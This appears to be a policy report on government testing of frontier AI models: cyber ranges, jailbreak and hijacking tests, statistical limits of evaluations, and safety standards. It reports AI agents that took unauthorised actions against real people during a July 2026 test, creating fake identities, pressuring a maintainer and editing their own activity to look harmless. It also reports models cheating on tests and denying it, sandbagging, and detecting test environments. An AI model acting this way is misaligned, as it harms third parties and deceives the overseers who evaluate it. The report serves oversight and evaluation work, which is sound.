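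Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could do, while a test without them measures what someone could do after stealing a copy or getting around the filters. Whether a model is covered should depend on the test without safeguards. Otherwise a developer could bring a dangerous model below the threshold by adding a filter that a thief would remove.

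Testing models without safeguards carries risks. In July 2026 Britain's AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber-safety filters. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI is now building stronger network controls. American testers who remove the same safeguards will need similar protection, so the secure environments may matter as much for containing a model as for preventing theft.

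### Keeping both sides' secrets

A developer that submits a model risks exposing its most valuable property. The order promises to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray notes that it left the details to negotiation and advises companies to study them before joining. The order also creates no rights that companies could enforce in court, so any binding protection must come from a separate agreement or existing law. The risk extends beyond the model's parameters, as the Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attacks on it.

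The simplest way to keep a model's parameters inside the company would be to leave the model on the developer's computers and let officials send it questions. But the developer's logs would then record every question from the government's classified benchmark. If officials run the tests on their own machines, the questions stay secret but the government needs a copy of the model. The reported use of high-security environments, with a record of each person's access, is a reasonable compromise as long as the developer can inspect that record after a suspected leak.

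Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers' home governments may object to sharing a model with the NSA, which gives those developers another reason to hesitate.

### What a 30-day wait costs

If a developer releases a major model every four months, a 30-day delay takes up a quarter of the time before its next release. During the delay, the developer loses sales while paying for idle capacity, and its customers go without the improved model. Hospitals and banks outside the group of trusted partners may also go without better protection against hackers.

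The actual delay can be much shorter. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after OpenAI began releasing it to some customers. Officials can also review a model while the developer runs its own final checks, so a 30-day review might delay the release by only a week or two. This overlap is harder to achieve if the government insists on a nearly final version, because the developer has little work left by then.

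Uncertainty may burden developers more than the review itself. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest group of tools while the administration finished the framework. Developers also update their models often, and repeating the full review for every small change would be wasteful. SB 53 requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer must explain how it decides what is substantial. The federal process needs a similar rule, preferably one not written by the developer.

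In principle, a company can avoid these burdens by declining to take part, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged afterwards.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is surprising, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

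The administration's supporters can make a fair case for exempting open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) observe in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that these models did not yet match the best closed American models in August. Open models are also cheaper, let businesses run AI on their own machines, and give customers an alternative to a few dominant companies. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the attention Chinese models have received. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seem to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition.

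None of this requires exempting models just because they are open. An exemption would make no difference to weak open models, which would fall below the capability threshold anyway. It would matter only once an open model became as capable as the leading closed ones, when a mistake would be hardest to undo. The EU's AI Act handles this better by excusing open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

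Critics disagree about whether the exemption helps the companies it covers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan reports that some open-model developers instead fear customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval. Both effects are possible, since a small software firm will probably choose the cheaper model, while a cautious bank may pay more for one that officials have examined. Open developers could avoid this disadvantage if the government let them submit models voluntarily, but in August they did not know whether it would.

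Testing American open models would not settle what to do about Chinese ones. Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never suited to them. CAISI can test their open models without permission, but only after release. The administration has considered other measures, including trade restrictions and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

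Officials were reconsidering the exemption within days of the briefings. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of WIRED's report, a White House official said the framework would probably extend to open models in the following months, once they reached the level of Mythos or GPT-5.6. Some officials worried that a wait of up to 30 days would hold back development. But the wait is easier to justify for a highly capable open model than for a closed one.

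## What is tested and what the results can show

Testers give a model tasks and score what it does. Governments have published far more about hacking tests than about any other kind, because a hacking task has a clear outcome and testers can repeat it on simulated computers. It is harder to measure how much a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, or how often it will go beyond its instructions.

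### Cyber tasks and simulated networks

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, which security specialists also use in contests. Testers hide a string of characters, called the flag, in a system with a weakness. They give the model a description of the task, some software tools and a token limit. An attempt succeeds if the model returns the flag, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

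Other tests check whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for each flaw the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. Real attackers study patches too, since many users are slow to install them. The model can earn up to 16 marks per flaw. The easiest are for steps such as reproducing a crash, and the hardest are for "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

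Evaluators test a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must work through the rest. The Last Ones, a range built by AISI, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Evaluators record whether the model finished and how many steps it completed, because a model that stalls at step 30 is much closer to success than one that stalls at step 2.

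A modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden jump on a cyber range, because long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If an attack has 32 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack in about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in about 72%.

### AISI's results, from Mythos to GPT-6.2 Astra

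In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. This score is the average of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens.

AISI then gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of the attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

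AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI drew no stronger conclusion because The Last Ones had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Later models soon overtook these results. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference The Decoder describes as within the margin of error. The 68.6% is also lower than the 73% that AISI first published for Mythos Preview, so scores from separate publications may not be comparable, even when they come from the same tester.

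AISI spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many good defensive practices, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and about $168 of model time, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

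AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the two Astra models' success a rapid advance since April. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had limited to approved customers in June, failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

### CAISI's results on Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed recent report covers Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It tested the closed American models with their outer filters switched off, but left in place the refusals developers had trained into them.

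The results below are percentages. The figure after each ± is the standard error, and doubling it gives an approximate 95% margin.

| Model | ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | CTF-Archive (capture the flag) | PortBench (private programming test) | SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
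| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. GPT-5.5 led by about 5 points on capture the flag, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a tie. A government that ranked the two models on a single test could easily misjudge which one needed more attention.

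The programming results show why an independent tester is useful. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. Public questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

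To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 had the same overall score as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. In cyber, which CAISI scores separately, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

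In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to CAISI (2026). Its average score of 32% on ExploitBench obscured its complete failure at arbitrary code execution, the stage that matters most to an attacker. It did not reach that stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on about 20.

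That publication gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. The difference is nearly three times the standard error, so the testers may have changed the set-up. A margin of error covers chance variation but not such changes.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also vary with the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier on a broad set of tests in the spring. In cyber tests, AISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 5 months before DeepSeek's model. Both estimates can be right, but officials who want to know how long hospitals and banks have to prepare for freely available hacking tools should use the one from the cyber tests.

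### What a few attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

| Model and range | Solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
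| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones, July | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do, and this is better evidence of progress.

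The GPT-6 Astra result leaves out any runs that did not finish. This is harmless if they ended because a server crashed, but it would make the model look more reliable than it was if the model tended to stall on the hardest parts.

Failures are even harder to interpret. If a model fails all ten attempts, a true success rate as high as about 26% is still plausible, so ten failures do not show that a model is safe. This figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, where p is the success rate. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower the bound to 1%. At $168 a run, that would cost roughly $50,000, which a government can afford, although failed runs may cost more than successful ones.

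A criminal can succeed with an unreliable model by making many attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). At $168 each, they would cost $8,400. A tester who made ten attempts with the same model would see no successes about 60% of the time.

An average success rate of 5% could mean that each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on any network, independent of earlier attempts. It could also mean that one network in 20 has a weakness the model always finds, and that the model never succeeds against the other 19. In the second case, repeating the attack on the same network doesn't help, so the attacker has to try many networks instead. Testers can distinguish the two cases only by repeating their attempts on several different networks.

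### Biological and chemical knowledge

Tests for biological and chemical danger usually start with questions about science and laboratory methods. Experts grade the answers, or another AI model does so using a marking scheme. Public tests of this sort avoid questions about weapons. GPQA Diamond, for example, contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists answer correctly and most other people get wrong. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Mythos Preview 92.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. Scores this close to the maximum can barely distinguish the models, and they don't measure what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

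AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, found that models were rapidly surpassing expert baselines. But a model that outscores a scientist on a written test may still give limited help to someone who cannot keep a sample sterile or work out why an experiment failed.

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure "uplift", the help a novice gets from a model. Testers recruit volunteers with no laboratory training and give them a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Experts mark the work without knowing which group each person was in.

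Suppose 12 of 30 volunteers succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The model appears to have doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the trial has not shown that the model helps. With 300 volunteers in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 13 and 27 points. Recruiting and supervising 600 people would take far longer than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, so before a release, testers will usually have to rely on written questions and on trials of older, weaker models.

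In October 2026 AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published specialised biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals achieves much less. The institute also studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing the material worked as a safeguard, but further training could sometimes undo it.

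### Whether safeguards hold

A safeguard test starts with a list of requests that a model should refuse. Testers send them first in plain words and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. They measure how often the model complies and how much useful detail it gives, since a model may comply but produce nonsense.

CAISI's cyber list has 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. For each model, testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and that the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when testers asked it to develop working attacks for ten ExploitBench tasks. An attacker could leave out the malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not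 check whether those answers were correct.

A model that resists known jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and used it against the best-defended systems. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software that kept adapting its attacks to the model, it resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

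Even a perfect score on a refusal test would give limited assurance about an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. The test still helps identify what a person with no technical skill could get from the model by asking.

### Behaviour outside instructions

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. To test for this, evaluators give the model an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, make a forbidden shortcut available, and count how often the model takes it.

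Results can differ sharply between simulations, so one simulation alone may not give a fair picture of a model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation, monitors raised 34 serious flags against GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for OpenAI's Sol. In one of Astra's cases, it read private messages using a password-like credential it had found. But in a simulation by AISI, Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which spread harmful code through software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

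Showing that misbehaviour is rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers would have to watch about 30,000 tasks without seeing any misbehaviour. A popular model could do that many tasks in an hour.

### The accident of July 2026

AISI's most striking evidence of such behaviour came from a test meant to measure hacking skill. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI was comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

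In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

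AISI had deliberately left the internet open to the agents, so they had not broken out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to finish within the agent's limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same. AISI had also not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably without detailed rules.

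The numbers do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. The actions occurred in 10 runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other 9 runs must be Mythos 5's, which would be about 21% of its 43. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The set-up was also unusual, so the figure cannot be applied to customers' ordinary use.

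AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

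These precautions were overdue. AISI says it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Under tighter controls, an agent that cannot download the tools a criminal would use may look less capable than it is. An approved list of tools would mostly prevent this, and is a small burden if it avoids involving people in an experiment without their consent.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

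Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, the model's scores fell by 5–10%. A limit on tokens can have a larger effect. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Testers should therefore treat a success as firm evidence of a capability, but a failure as evidence only of what the model can do with the prompt and tokens they gave it.

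Cheating can have the opposite effect. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five frontier models it had examined cheated on cyber tasks by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models did not admit it when asked. Testers have to read the records of successful runs to find out how the model got its answer. They may want to keep some cases of cheating, since real attackers also ignore rules, but a model that found the answer in a badly hidden file has not demonstrated hacking skill.

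A more difficult problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment that it had taken steps to disguise. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. After the July accident, AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real.

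Testers can look for clues in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this method is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace checking written reasoning. If this continues, good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence.

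Time pressure makes all of these problems worse. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. AISI could run many attempts at once, but a typical successful run took 15 hours, which left few chances to study one batch, improve the prompts and try again. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, whose median was almost 43 hours, testers would have had time for only two rounds.

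Results also go out of date. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A released model can also improve after its test if its developer trains it further or users give it better tools.

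### From a capability to real harm

In a cyber range, the model starts with access to the network, and gaining that access is the hardest part of some real attacks. The Last Ones also had no defenders to notice an intruder and disconnect the machine, and its designers had planted a route to the end, so one was guaranteed to exist. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, which removes the objection about the planted route and weakens the argument that models can defeat only badly defended networks. It remains uncertain how they would do against experienced staff actively defending the network.

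Filters and account checks may make a closed model much less dangerous as sold to customers than as tested in AISI's laboratory. Laboratory results are a better guide to the capabilities criminals will get from an open-weight model.

This makes comparisons with earlier models especially useful. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. The Decoder reports that AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. For a hospital like Alder Creek, with one technician, a test result published when a closed model comes out may therefore be most useful as a warning that anyone might be able to download a similar model within about half a year.

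## How common standards are made

Two testers can report different scores for the same model because they gave it different prompts, token limits or numbers of attempts. Agreeing on a method makes their scores comparable, but it does not settle what a developer should do about a high score. Standards bodies, legislators and companies were working on both problems in 2026. They had made more progress on simple tests and company procedures than on deciding how much risk is too much.

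### Measurement, process and outcome

A measuring standard specifies how to run a test and report the result. A process standard lists steps that a developer must take, such as assessing risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting incidents. An outcome standard sets the maximum level of risk that a model may pose.

Suppose a law requires a developer to take reasonable care that its model does not help criminals attack hospitals. Two honest companies could read this duty very differently. Legislators could make it more precise with any of these rules:

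| Kind of standard | The duty rewritten | How a dangerous model could still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Before release, run the model ten times on each of 50 specified imitation hospital networks, with and without safeguards, and publish every result, including unfinished runs. | The developer publishes a very high score and releases the model anyway. |
| Process | Before release, write an assessment of how criminals could misuse the model, and have a manager outside the sales department approve it. Report any attack on a hospital within 72 hours. | The manager approves a careless assessment. |
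| Outcome | With safeguards on, the model must succeed in no more than 5% of its attempts to break into the 50 networks. | The imitation networks are harder to break into than real hospitals. |

An outcome standard comes closest to what the public wants, but someone has to justify the limit it sets. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can check a design against that figure using decades of data on how often parts break. Nobody has comparable data linking a model's success on imitation networks to attacks on real hospitals, so it would be hard to justify a limit of 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

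A limit must also account for chance. Under the rule for the imaginary model Heron, a developer must check its customers' identities if its model breaks into more than 15 of 50 networks (30%). The rule should cover a model whose true success rate is 36%. But if each network is an independent trial, that model will break into 15 or fewer about 23% of the time, and its developer won't have to check identities. With 500 networks and the same 30% limit, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time. An outcome standard therefore has to include a measuring standard, which sets the number of trials and whether uncertain results count for or against the developer.

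### Agreeing on how to measure

NIST's guidance on testing is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2, and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers tests that software can run and mark without a person reading each answer.

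The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators that builds on NIST's work. The guide still cited the draft of AI 800-2 in July, so NIST had probably not finished the document by then. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to compare automated marks with human judgements on a sample of answers. It also tells them to record every change to their prompts and its effect on the results.

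Its most useful advice is that evaluators comparing models should always mark answers in the same way, but may give the models different prompts if they want to know the most each one can do. A prompt that suits one model can hide another's ability, so identical prompts can be less fair than they look. CAISI saw this when GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell without the prompt its developer recommends.

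Ten governments have so far agreed mainly on how to run the easiest tests. The guide leaves out tests of agents, safeguards, uplift and unwanted behaviour, so it omits most of the evidence that would matter in a release decision. Many of its practices would still apply to testing agents. Members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that month, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

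Another NIST report, AI 800-3, is about how to interpret a score. If Heron always breaks into the same 21 of the 50 networks, repeating the test will give 42% every time, so its score on those networks is certain. But as an estimate for hospital networks in general, 42% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, because a different 50 might have been easier or harder. NIST proposes a statistical model that treats each question's difficulty as a draw from a wider pool. NIST tried this method on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates how hard each question is, which can help evaluators spot faulty questions.

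NIST has since begun to work on harder subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) opened the draft on uplift for comment. NIST (2026) is also taking comments, until 18 December, on a taxonomy of attacks against AI systems, including agents. A shared vocabulary is a modest achievement, but laboratories cannot compare their results if they disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

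NIST also provides its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data available nowhere else. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that handle both images and text, and developers will not see the test data in advance.

Private companies write some of the tests too. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Meta, whose models the government may want to test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. This need not bias the questions, but CAISI should have independent chemists check them.

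### What joint testing has found

Members of the international network have also run tests together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. In early 2025 members tested two other open-weight models in ten languages. That July they tested agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of private information and hacking.

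The institutes designed these exercises to improve their methods, and the results show that laboratories can easily disagree for mundane reasons. Scores depended on settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of randomness in a model's answers. Automated graders helped but made enough mistakes that people had to check their work. The language tests also showed that the models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English.

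These exercises give little idea of how far two institutes would differ on a frontier model today. Medical laboratories measure such differences by analysing identical samples independently and comparing the results. AI institutes could do the same with one model and one written protocol. The differences might be large, since even CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 changed within two weeks. A government that wants to attach consequences to a threshold needs to know whether institutes in London and Washington could reach different verdicts on the same model.

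### Turning duties into procedures

Legislators have found process standards easier to write, probably because a legislator can require a risk assessment without knowing what score is safe. NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance of this kind. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists a second draft of AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people will misuse a model, with comments due in March 2025.

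The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it gives few details. Independent experts wrote more detailed guidance in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

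That chapter is mostly a process standard. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess each model and send the AI Office a report on it. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the chapter's third appendix also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to provide some information about behaviour outside the test.

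The Code comes close to an outcome standard by requiring developers to define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. But each developer chooses its own levels, so one company could rule out a model that gives a novice modest help with a biological weapon, while another rules out only substantial help. The AI Office can challenge a weak choice, and over time its challenges might produce a common limit.

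The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing more formal standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The work has concentrated on systems for uses such as hiring and medical devices rather than on frontier models, and has been slow. The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, but the first draft went out for public comment only that October. Until suitable standards exist, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code.

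Worldwide standards come from two organisations whose members are national standards bodies: ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how a company should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility, reviews risks and corrects mistakes. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those auditors. A certificate shows that the company has a working management system, but the auditor does not test whether its model can hack computer systems. National bodies often take about three years to agree on a standard, and developers replace their models several times in that period.

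California and New York have made similar procedures compulsory. Both states require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they protect their models from theft, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which gives NIST's voluntary documents some indirect legal force. The developer still chooses the thresholds for dangerous capability, but California can penalise it for breaking its own published rules.

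Even these closely related laws differ on how quickly companies must report incidents. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York will allow 72 hours. A company operating in both states and the EU may face three deadlines for one break-in, each with its own definition of a reportable event. It could meet the shortest deadline every time, but early reports contain more errors, and writing them takes staff away from containing the damage.

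OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible rules that Congress could later turn into a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to Willing (2026), in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*. In August it proposed stronger duties for SB 53, including monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face the month before. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025 partly because, without a common minimum, competition could tempt developers to weaken their safety programmes. Both companies have an interest in rules that resemble what they already do, but OpenAI's monitoring proposal would address a gap in reviews that start shortly before release.

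### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent it from entering other people's systems.
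2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. The accord is a process standard, with no test or score for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that some of the six firms were already taking some of these steps.

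Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump defended self-policing by saying the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, although CAISI and AISI have been examining them for years. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the leading companies' intentions must match the public interest, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its text states that Congress may eventually write the steps into law.

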